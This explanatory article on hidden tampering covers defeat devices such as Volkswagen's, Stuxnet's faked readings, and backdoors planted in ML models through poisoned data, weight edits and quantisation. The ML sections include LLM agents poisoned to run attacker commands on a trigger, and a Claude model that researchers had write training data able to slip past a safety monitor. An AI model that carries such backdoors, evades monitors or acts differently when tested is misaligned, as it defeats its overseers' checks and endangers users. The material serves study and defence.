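The method requires compilers that always turn the same input into the same output, as well as the source code, which makers of consumer devices rarely publish. The second compiler can have other flaws as long as it doesn't contain the same backdoor, and that is much easier to believe if the compiler comes from an unrelated supplier.

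Thompson's attack is also not necessarily permanent. It has to recognise the login program and the compiler from patterns in their source code. As programmers rewrite those programs over the years, the patterns may stop matching, and the backdoor then disappears unless somebody updates it.

### False readings at a uranium plant

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It altered the code in the Siemens industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges, causing them to operate under damaging conditions. It also recorded readings from normal operation and played them back during the attack, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

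The worm also hid its changes to the code. Engineers who used an infected computer to read the program on a controller saw a version without the additions. Inspecting the code repeatedly would not have revealed them, because the attackers had already changed the software used to read it.

Stuxnet broke centrifuges in Iran, and international inspectors saw an unusual number taken out of service before the worm was discovered. But centrifuges of this type often failed anyway, and the breakage alone did not reveal the cause. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm while investigating Windows computers in Iran that kept restarting.

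The replayed readings could deceive only people who relied on the screens. A speed gauge connected separately to a centrifuge would have immediately shown a different speed. The premise about self-reporting therefore holds for reports that pass through altered software, and an owner with no other source of information is seriously exposed. But the altered software cannot falsify a measurement that bypasses the device.

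### Passing the test

The enormous number of possible inputs makes testing look more hopeless than it is. A tester does not need to try every picture to find a fault that affects many of them. If a fault affects a share p of ordinary inputs, the chance that n independent tests include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose somebody alters a camera so that it misses one extra visitor in 100. A tester who tries 300 ordinary visits has a 95% chance of encountering at least one of those extra misses. Recognising such a miss as tampering is harder, because even an untouched detector makes many errors. If the fault affects only one visit in a million, the chance of encountering it in 300 visits falls to 0.03%.

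A fault that appears only in real use is harder to detect than a rare one. Appel points out that altered voting-machine firmware can count correctly except in real elections, so no number of test votes will expose it. One proposed safeguard is to test some machines on election day under realistic conditions. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, objects that this assumes nobody secretly signals to the malicious code whether it is being tested.

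Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software recognised official emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on. These tests take place on rollers in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds and the steering wheel hardly moves, and the software looked for signs like these. On the road it turned the controls down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The first American ones were from the 2009 model year, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015.

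Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped. The research group that commissioned the work had expected the American diesels to do well. Two Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, which the researchers could see without reading the engine software. Regulators didn't get an explanation until more than a year after the results came out.

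Volkswagen had two unusual advantages. It had approved the software for its own cars, so the software would have passed a signature or hash check, and it knew the test procedure in advance. An intruder who alters a home camera's software has no official test to recognise, but most homes also have no regulator or researchers with measuring equipment who might detect the change.

Stuxnet and the Volkswagen software are well known because people found them. They show that outside measurements can expose a careful deception, but they don't show how many others have stayed hidden.

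### Checking the result instead of the software

To deal with voting software that nobody can be sure of, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a property called software independence. A voting system has this property if an unnoticed fault or alteration in its software can never lead to "an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The software could still change the winner, but there must be some way to find out. Rivest summarizes the approach as verifying the election results rather than the voting system.

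A purely electronic voting machine stores votes only in its memory, so a recount just reads the same numbers again. Appel contrasts it with a bank's cash machine, where customers can help check the record. But nobody can ask voters how they voted, because the ballot is secret.

Hand-marked paper ballots pass the test. A scanner may miscount them, but the paper stays the same, so officials can count some of the ballots by hand and compare the totals. Suppose altered scanners miscount in 20 of 400 precincts. If officials hand-count 50 randomly chosen precincts, they have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 20.

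This avoids the problem that defeated the emissions tests. Officials can draw the sample of precincts after the scanners have reported their totals, so the software cannot detect which results will be checked and behave differently for them.

Rivest also defines a strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct the error without holding the election again. Paper can provide this too, since a full hand count gives the right result.

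The definition leaves some loose ends. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, point out that, read literally, it would accept a system that raises the alarm after every election. They restate it in logic, using audits that may fail an election only if something is wrong. Let P[S] be the voting system with correct software, P[S′] the same system with altered software, and a(E′) the verdict of an audit on one run E′ of the altered system. In the stricter of their versions, every run must satisfy

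result(E′) is a result that P[S] could have given for the same votes, or a(E′) = F

where F means that the audit has found a fault. A looser version requires only that some run fail the audit, which would let an altered system get away with a wrong result most of the time.

They also argue that software independence makes sense only relative to a particular set of audits, which must be legal and affordable. Even when a system allows people to check an election, they may not do so. Rivest counts a machine that prints a ballot for the voter to review as software-independent, assuming enough voters will review it. But Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check such printouts and are unlikely to notice changes. This is a good reason to prefer hand-marked ballots, which voters fill in directly.

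Paper ballots also need protection between the vote and the audit, often with seals. Vice's *Security Seals Used to Protect Voting Machines Can Be Easily Opened* reports that a researcher in Michigan defeated the plastic ties on ballot bags with a shim cut from a soda can. Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011) argues that for seals to work, candidates, parties and the public must all be able to learn how they work and witness the inspections. To its author's knowledge, nobody had ever tried this. Swapping paper in many places without being seen is still harder than altering one piece of software that many machines use.

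Version 2.0 of the US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, from February 2021, includes the principle and extends it to hardware faults.

### Which devices have anything like a paper ballot

Some device outputs are easy to check independently. An ordinary thermometer will show whether a smart thermostat is giving false temperatures. A continuous glucose sensor can be compared with a finger-prick test, and a 3D-printed part can be measured with a ruler or callipers. In each case the owner can choose when to check, and the device cannot detect the check in advance.

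Tampering is harder to detect when a device reports on brief events. An altered wearable heart monitor can still show a believable pulse, which its owner can check by counting with two fingers. But if it fails to report a few minutes of irregular rhythm during the night, the heart may be beating normally by the time a doctor examines it, and the monitor holds the only record of that night.

Outputs that are supposed to be random have no correct answer to compare them with. A casino can check that a card shuffler returns all 52 cards, but every order is equally likely in a fair shuffle. The casino would need records of many shuffles to find a bias, and it might still find nothing if the machine shuffled fairly but leaked the order to a player.

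A hacked device may also do harm without changing its visible output. TV boxes infected with BADBOX 2.0 played films normally while criminals sold access to the owners' internet connections. The home router can keep a separate record of this traffic, but few people read their router's logs, and some routers are compromised too.

The owner of a home camera can easily check a false alert by looking out of the window. If the camera fails to report a visitor, its stored video might show the person, but the same altered software may control the video. A second camera helps if it runs different software, though two brands can share the same supplier's code. Rivest doubts that using voting machines from several vendors would solve the equivalent problem in elections, since each machine would still depend on its own software. Even if the second camera is independent, somebody has to compare the recordings,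 and most owners would think of doing that only after something had gone missing.

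## Models that misbehave only on a secret signal, and the poisoned data that trains them

Volkswagen's programmers had to write out the conditions by which the engine software recognised an emissions test. A machine-learning model can contain the same sort of rule in its weights, without any line of code that states it. Such a rule is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

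On a home camera, the trigger might be a particular sticker on a jacket. The detector would miss the person wearing it but detect other visitors as usual. An owner who compared the camera with a second one for a month would find nothing unusual unless someone wearing the sticker came past.

### Errors, biases and backdoors

Small detectors make many unplanned errors that are hard to predict, and these explain most missed visitors. An error that follows a pattern is called a bias. For example, a detector might miss more people at night because most of its training pictures show daylight. Nobody planted this bias, and a tester with enough night pictures can find it.

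In an adversarial example, the attacker alters the input and leaves the model alone, as with the photograph of a car that hid a person from the Wyze camera. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares such inputs to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker has to search for a picture that happens to work, and the ones that HiddenLayer's researchers printed were unreliable. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger first and then makes the model respond to it, so the trigger can be as ordinary as a yellow sticky note. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise some property of an input and treat that input differently.

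Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Gu and colleagues express the attacker's aim as two conditions on F, the model that the user receives:

accuracy of F on the user's own test images ≥ a*

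F(x) = l(x) for every input x that contains the trigger

Here a* is the lowest accuracy the user will accept, and l(x) is the false answer the attacker has chosen for x. The user can check the first condition but not the second, because only the attacker knows the trigger. A detector with a clean accuracy of 86% and an attack success rate of 99% will score about 86% on any test that leaves out the sticker.

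### A unit that recognises one pattern

A very small backdoor shows how a model can keep its clean accuracy. Take four pixels in the corner of an image, each either black (0) or white (1), and let the trigger be one particular pattern with two white pixels and two black ones. A hidden unit, which computes one of the intermediate numbers inside a network, adds the two pixels that should be 1, subtracts the two that should be 0, and then subtracts a threshold of 1.5:

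h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − 1.5)

The unit outputs 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on the exact pattern. Every wrong pixel lowers the sum by 1, so the other 15 patterns give a negative result, which ReLU replaces with zero.

The next layer multiplies h by a weight of −100 and adds the result to the evidence for a person. In the camera example, that evidence was 0.85 and the score was 0.70. With the trigger in view, the evidence becomes 0.85 − 50 = −49.15 and the score is practically zero. With any other pattern, the unit adds −100 × 0 = 0 and the score stays at exactly 0.70, so the backdoor does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

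A tester would soon find the four-pixel version, since one random pattern in 16 sets it off. A version with 40 pixels, 20 of each kind, and a threshold of 19.5 is set off by only one pattern in 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). Someone who tries 10,000 random patterns has roughly a 1 in 110 million chance of finding that one.

This calculation changes for real images, because a camera's pixels have many shades and its sensor adds noise. If each of the 40 pixels is off by 2% of the range from black to white, the sum falls from 20 to 19.2 and the trigger fails. In practice, an attacker would have to lower the threshold. At 17.5, the unit still fires with up to two completely wrong pixels, so 821 black-and-white patterns set it off, or one in about 1.3 billion. Random testing is still very unlikely to find the trigger.

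Photographs also aren't random, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and some patterns never occur. Gu and colleagues used a standard collection of handwritten digits in which the bottom right corner is always dark, so a single bright pixel there was enough for a trigger. Random black-and-white noise would set it off half the time, but no genuine digit in the collection would. How well a trigger is hidden therefore depends much more on whether testers' pictures happen to contain it than on the number of possible patterns. The risk of setting it off by accident likewise depends on how often it appears in everyday pictures, so a sticker that many people wear would soon cause a run of missed visitors.

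### How examples plant the rule

An attacker who has the finished model file could write such a unit into it by hand. Data poisoning does not require access to the file. The attacker adds chosen examples to the training data, and the maker's own training program produces the harmful weights.

Training shows the model an example, compares its score with the correct label and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For the last stage of the camera's model, the usual rule is

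change in weight = −rate × (score − label) × input

The label is 1 if the picture shows a person and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is a small number that the trainer chooses.

Suppose the last stage has one more input, which is 1 when the sticker is in view and 0 otherwise, with a weight that starts at 0. The attacker adds to the training data a photo of a person wearing the sticker, labeled "no person". The model gives the photo a score of 0.70 for "person". At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight for the sticker falls by 0.35, and the weight for an upright outline, whose input is 0.9, falls by 0.315.

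The next photo shows a person without a sticker and has the right label. If the score is again about 0.70, the outline's weight goes up by 0.135. The sticker's weight doesn't change, because its input is 0. Photos like this one therefore keep undoing the poisoned photos' effect on the outline's weight, but not their effect on the sticker's. After enough photos of both kinds, the sticker has a large negative weight, and the model recognises ordinary visitors about as well as it would have without the poisoned photos.

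A real network has no ready-made input that signals a sticker, so it has to learn to detect one during training. Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks do learn this. They considered customers who pay an outside company to train a model. In their experiments, the dishonest trainer could change anything about the training but had to return a network with the structure the customer had ordered. The researchers copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies and gave them false labels.

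For the handwritten digits, they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. With the single bright pixel as the trigger, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the altered images, and its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also found filters in the first layer of backdoored networks that had specialised in recognising the trigger, the trained counterpart of the 40-pixel unit.

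The researchers then trained a detector for American traffic signs. When a stop sign had a yellow square on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unpoisoned data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This one photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but gives little idea of how often it would work at dusk, in rain or from across the street.

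Device makers often start from a model trained by someone else and adapt it. Gu and colleagues tested this case by taking a detector with a backdoor and retraining its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new detector got 74.9% of ordinary signs right and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A detector adapted from a model without a backdoor got 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor was much weaker after retraining, but a maker who had never seen the trigger would still have shipped part of it.

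### Two hundred and fifty documents

In the digit experiments, the attack still worked when only 10% of the training images were poisoned. A dishonest trainer can easily arrange that, but an outsider rarely controls a tenth of the training data. Outsiders probably have their best opportunity with large language models, the kind behind chatbots, because these models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post.

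Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which made large models look safer, since even 0.1% of their data is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

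Most of the poisoned documents opened with a passage from a genuine document, followed by the trigger phrase and then random text. They were meant to train a model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a piece of text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text.

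With 250 documents, the rise at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave them no noticeable protection.

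The sticker's weight suggests a partial explanation. Training on text without the trigger does not directly push the model to change its response to the trigger, so adding more of that text has little effect. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may make up for any dilution.

Training on clean text after the poisoned data did weaken the backdoor. In an experiment that needed less compute, the researchers took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from near 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poisoned data through the earlier training. The simple picture of one weight per feature doesn't account for this decline. In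 a real network, many behaviours share the same weights, so training on anything can disturb a backdoor.

A maker that keeps training an old model on clean data may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there. But if it trains each new version from scratch on the same collection, the poisoned documents still in that collection can plant the backdoor again.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a general model to a particular job. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference to the attack. The model behaved normally without the trigger, even with similar phrases. The researchers got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5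 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

These experiments leave much open. Gibberish is of little use for deceiving a device's owner, who would notice it at once. A model with 13 billion parameters is far smaller than today's leading systems, though much larger than anything a home camera runs. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated scheme for stealing data.

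### Harder behaviour takes more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous behaviour and continued through the later stages of training. They built AI agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent write a command to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the main training text and used clean data in the later stages.

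The backdoor survived. With poison in 0.1% of the text, the largest model, with four billion parameters, produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of the test requests that contained one kind of trigger, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the difference comes from model size. Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 tries per request and counted the attack as successful if any try produced a bad command. This measure is generous, although an attacker whose target has many users does get many tries.

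Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on general ability tests. At the largest size, poisoned models scored 58.5% and unpoisoned models scored 58.3%.

The trigger in those tests was ordinary text that the victim's own computer would supply, so the attacker would not have to deliver a signal. The text would look harmless to anyone who read it. A rarer trigger, hidden in material the agent had to read, worked on only 10.5% of requests with the largest model.

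The 0.1% came to roughly half a million documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also made one run with 2,500 documents and the rarer trigger, and the finished agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests. Those documents were short and held around 500,000 tokens in total, not much more than the 420,000 with which Souly and colleagues had reliably produced gibberish. A similar quantity of poison thus produced the harder behaviour only rarely after the clean stages of training. That low rate may be enough for an attacker who needs one success among thousands of users, but it is of little use against a single household.

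Other experiments in 2026 needed different numbers of poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that secretly misuse their software tools, reports that no backdoor took hold in fine-tuning with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up about half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000, and near the boundary it depended on the random starting conditions of the run. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change what an existing model does. Its experiments with a model of seven billion parameters used at most 50 poisoned examples, and that model needed fewer than one of 1.5 billion did. The larger model's accuracy on inputs without the secret signal stayed between 96.6% and 98.3%. Most of these settings had only one to three runs, so the exact threshold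 is uncertain.

Souly and colleagues and *SilentCall* agree that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. The number needed ranges from tens to thousands, depending on the behaviour, the model and the stage of training, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

### Clean data that makes the poison work

In *SilentCall*, clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When the training data held at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With less clean data, the models tended to misbehave in ordinary use too, where a tester could see it.

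Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data does almost nothing by itself and produces a backdoor only after somebody adds clean data of the same kind.

One experiment used a small network that already recognised handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After this training, the network classified nearly every patched 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a 7, but only 9.8% of the other patched digits.

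Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with their correct labels. The network misread 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, although its training data contained no poisoned examples of those digits. It made this mistake on at most 0.3% of unpatched digits. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate for patched digits to 6.2%, so the amount of added data cannot explain the change.

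In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears with one of the shapes 0 to 4, and the label is always 7. From these pictures alone, the network could learn to link the label to the patch, the shape, or a mixture of both. The clean pictures show the same shapes with other labels, so only the patch can explain the 7s in the poisoned pictures. The network therefore learns to label any digit with the patch as a 7.

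The effect also occurs in language models, even when the poisoned data has no visible connection with the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and neither did mixing them with general instructions instead of the ordinary model's lists.

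Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a small statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present. There are nₚ poisoned examples and n꜀ clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data that differs from the poison only in lacking the trigger. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Linking it to the task is easier, so a is much smaller than c.

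For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data instead leaves L at 0.03. Under the formula, a minimum amount of poison is also necessary. With only 100 poisoned examples, L cannot rise above 0.06, however much clean data there is.

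The formula matches the overall pattern of the results but misses some details. It does not predict, for example, that one of the two language models would learn the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The language models were small, and the researchers had made the poisoned data themselves.

The finding conflicts less with the earlier ones than it seems to. Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of clean and poisoned harmful requests in their fine-tuning data, so it already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. This may be why further clean data made so little difference in the Souly experiments.

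A cautious device maker might test a suspicious batch of data by training a trial model on it, then add the batch to its main collection if nothing looks wrong. In the German experiment, this test would have found nothing, and adding the batch would have created the backdoor.

### Getting past a screen

A maker can also check training examples one by one and throw out the bad ones. This should catch crude poison, such as a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. It would not have caught the lists of numbers, because no single example showed anything wrong.

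In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor for harmful content and still make a small research model misbehave. Anthropic uses a similar monitor as one of several defences. Claude could test its data on the monitor any number of times, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play.

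The researchers deliberately designed the set-up to favour the attacker. An outsider would normally have to guess what a company's monitor looks for, and would get few chances to find out. But Claude did the searching, which once took skilled people, so a determined attacker could make more attempts by using more computing time.

A camera maker's exposure to poisoned data depends largely on who can contribute training examples. Wyze, for example, uses customers' feedback, which gives customers some influence over what later models learn. False reports from a few hundred accounts could look like ordinary mistakes. A person who checked each picture would probably correct the labels, which would remove the poison even if nobody noticed the recurring sticker. But makers of cheap devices have little money to spend on such checking.

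If poisoned data does get through, signatures and hashes offer no protection, because the maker itself approves the resulting model.

### Poison without a trigger

Some attackers may have no use for a secret signal. If an attacker wants a model to give everyone bad advice about a particular medicine, the poisoned data only has to make the model wrong about that one subject.

Alber and colleagues studied poisoned training data in medical language models (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that misinformation in 0.001% of the training data raised the rate of harmful answers by 4.8% but did not change the models' scores on standard medical tests. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the same research that test scores cannot be the main evidence that a medical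 model is safe. It adds that, for medical tools that look things up or act on their own, instructions hidden in the documents they read are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

Without a trigger, the argument about the sticker's weight no longer applies. Honest examples pair the same kinds of input with the right answers, so they directly counteract the poison, and its share of the data should matter again. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers some support for this. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. Broad misbehaviour appeared only once the bad examples made up somewhere between 25% and 75% of the total.

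That seems to conflict with the 0.001% figure, but the two experiments measured different things. The relevant figure may be the poison's share of the training text about one subject. A rare disease might appear in so few accurate documents that a small amount of misinformation makes up much of what the model learns about it. If so, poison without a trigger would work best on narrow subjects, which general tests hardly cover.

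The same could happen to a camera's person detector. Suppose its maker tests it on 10,000 pictures, of which 50 show somebody in a wheelchair, and poisoned data has made it miss 40 wheelchair users it would otherwise have found. Its overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, which the maker could easily attribute to chance. A separate test on pictures of wheelchair users would expose the fault, since no secret signal is needed to trigger it. But the maker could not tell from the result alone whether somebody had poisoned the data or the detector was biased because the data contained too few wheelchair users.

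## Altering a model after training, in its file or in memory

Data poisoning requires some influence over a model before its maker finishes it, but an attacker who gets into a device later can change the finished model. A change to the model's file in storage survives a restart, but an inspector can compare the altered file with the original. A change to the copy in working memory leaves the file intact and lasts only until the device reloads the model.

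### New weights and extra branches

Lowering a single weight suppressed the alert in the camera example, but a change that crude would make a real camera miss nearly everyone, and the owner would soon notice. To stay hidden, an attacker has to change the model's output on only a few chosen inputs.

The software that runs models on phones makes altering a model harder. It treats the model as read-only and runs it only from picture to answer, whereas training also needs the reverse calculation, which shows how each weight affects the error. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, TYPHON, that gets around both restrictions. The attacker rebuilds the model in an editable form, computes new values for selected weights without any training, and writes them in. The altered model can fail on targeted inputs or respond to a trigger while handling ordinary inputs as before.

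The hard part is choosing which weights to change. ResNet-50, a mid-sized image-recognition network, has about 25 million weights, and most contribute to many different answers. Changing the wrong ones damages the model in ways the owner might notice.

An attack called DeepPayload avoids this search by leaving the original weights alone. The attacker unpacks the model into its list of operations, adds a small second network that looks for the trigger, and packs everything up again. In simplified form, the new model computes

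answer = (1 − t) × original answer + t × attacker's answer

where t is 1 if the small network detects the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. When t is 0, the original answer passes through unchanged. Clean accuracy therefore depends only on how often the small network raises a false alarm. If it does so on one ordinary picture in 1,000, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The weakness of this method is that the altered file contains a branch that the maker never designed, and an engineer who lists the model's operations could spot it.

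Another attack, BARWM, leaves the model's structure unchanged and also hides the trigger. The trigger is a change to the picture that is too small to see and differs from one picture to the next, so there is no recurring sticker to notice. The attack probably works better on image files than through cameras, since a lens and a noisy sensor would blur such faint changes.

MalModel mainly uses the model to hide malicious code. The attacker stores the code among the model's learned weights, which turns an ordinary-looking Android app into malware. The code does not stand out because it takes up only a few numbers among millions of weights.

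An attacker can also change the preprocessing without altering the model file. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that adds code to an app where it resizes, rotates or recolours each picture. A camera altered this way could turn every frame upside down before passing it to a detector trained mostly on upright people. The hash of the model file would still match the maker's, so an inspector would have to check the surrounding program too.

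### A backdoor that rounding switches on

Quantisation lets an attacker plant a backdoor that does nothing in the model the maker tests. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that relies on the small errors introduced when the maker converts the weights to 8-bit whole numbers.

A simplified example shows how rounding can do this. Suppose 400 intermediate signals in the camera's model are each 1 when a certain sticker is in view and 0 otherwise. The attacker gives 220 of them a weight of 0.009 and the other 180 a weight of −0.011. With the sticker in view, they add up to

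(220 × 0.009) − (180 × 0.011) = 1.98 − 1.98 = 0

so the sticker has no effect. The maker then quantises the model with a scale of 0.02. The weight 0.009 is less than half a step, so it rounds to 0. The weight −0.011 is slightly more than half a step, so it rounds to −0.02. The same sum is now

(220 × 0) − (180 × 0.02) = −3.6

The evidence for a person drops from 0.85 to −2.75, and the score drops from 0.70 to 0.06. Without the sticker, all 400 signals are 0, and the two versions of the model differ only by the usual rounding errors.

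In this attack, the maker's own conversion tool completes the tampering. The attacker has to act before the conversion, for example by publishing a ready-made model that device makers adapt for their products. A maker who tests the original model for hidden behaviour could find nothing, however good the test, because the sticker has no effect on that version.

### Google's filter for nude pictures

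SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. It checks pictures for sensitive content on the phone itself, so they don't have to leave the device. Google Messages uses the service to blur nudity and show a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) describe copying the model from a Pixel 6 and using the copy to fool the filter.

The model was easy to find because its file was unencrypted and had its format's standard marking. The model takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and returns four scores. The researchers fed it explicit and harmless pictures and found that the explicit ones pushed some scores above 0.5.

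The weights had been quantised to 8-bit whole numbers, which do not allow the reverse calculation the researchers needed. This gave the model no real protection, because they converted the weights back to approximate real values by multiplication and saw no significant difference between this reconstruction and the original.

Guyomard and colleagues then used the reconstructed model to calculate, for each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, whether raising or lowering it slightly would move the answer toward the one they wanted. They changed all the numbers by a small step and repeated the calculation. Their published script does this 100 times and by default lets no number move from its original value by more than 1% of the full range. The changes are too small to see but together can reverse the model's decision.

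Google Messages blurred all three altered but harmless pictures sent to an Android phone. The same method should let an explicit picture through unblurred, although the article doesn't illustrate that case for ethical reasons. The pictures had to be in a format that keeps every pixel exact, because ordinary JPEG compression would have removed part of the changes.

The attack on SafetyCore used adversarial examples and left Google's model on the phone unchanged. The researchers thought a backdoor might be unnecessary, since changing the pictures achieved the same thing. Their success shows that an outsider can get the complete weights of a widely used filter and convert them into a form suitable for further work, and these are also early steps in an attack like TYPHON.

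### Getting the change into someone else's device

Huang and colleagues warn that access to a model does not by itself make an attack on it practical. An attacker who changes an app's preprocessing has to persuade the victim to install the altered app, and the researchers consider such tampering impractical and detectable once an app is on users' phones. To use a backdoor, an attacker must get the altered model into the device and later put the trigger in front of it. Putting a trigger in front of a security camera is easy, but getting an altered model into the camera is as hard as getting one into a phone.

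A change that works on one device may also fail on another. Huang and colleagues give the example of a poisoned model that drains the battery without losing accuracy. It produces fewer zeros in its intermediate results, which wastes energy on chips that save power by skipping zeros. The attack may have no effect on chips that don't skip zeros.

Flaws in other software can give an attacker access to a model. In August 2026 Nvidia fixed a serious flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and persistently change a model's behaviour. They used DNS rebinding, in which a web page makes the visitor's browser contact programs on the visitor's own network. Such an attacker does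 not need to touch the machine or persuade its owner to install anything.

Research on defences has concentrated instead on theft of intellectual property. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, half of the papers on defences dealt with it, compared with about a quarter of the papers on attacks. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial examples, which none of the defence papers addressed. One likely reason is that a company loses money when a rival copies its model, while the harm from false results falls mainly on the device's owner.

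### What one changed bit does to a weight

A device calculates with the weights in its working memory, and comparing files cannot reveal a change to them. The smallest possible change is one bit, and its effect depends heavily on which bit changes.

A weight in the common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

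The weight 0.5 has a sign and fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, which gives 2^(−1) = 0.5. If the first exponent bit changes from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254. The weight then becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which makes any answer that depends on it meaningless.

| How the device stores 0.5 | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit number | Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
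| 32-bit number | Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |
| 16-bit number | Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 8-bit whole number, scale 0.018 | Highest bit | −1.8 |

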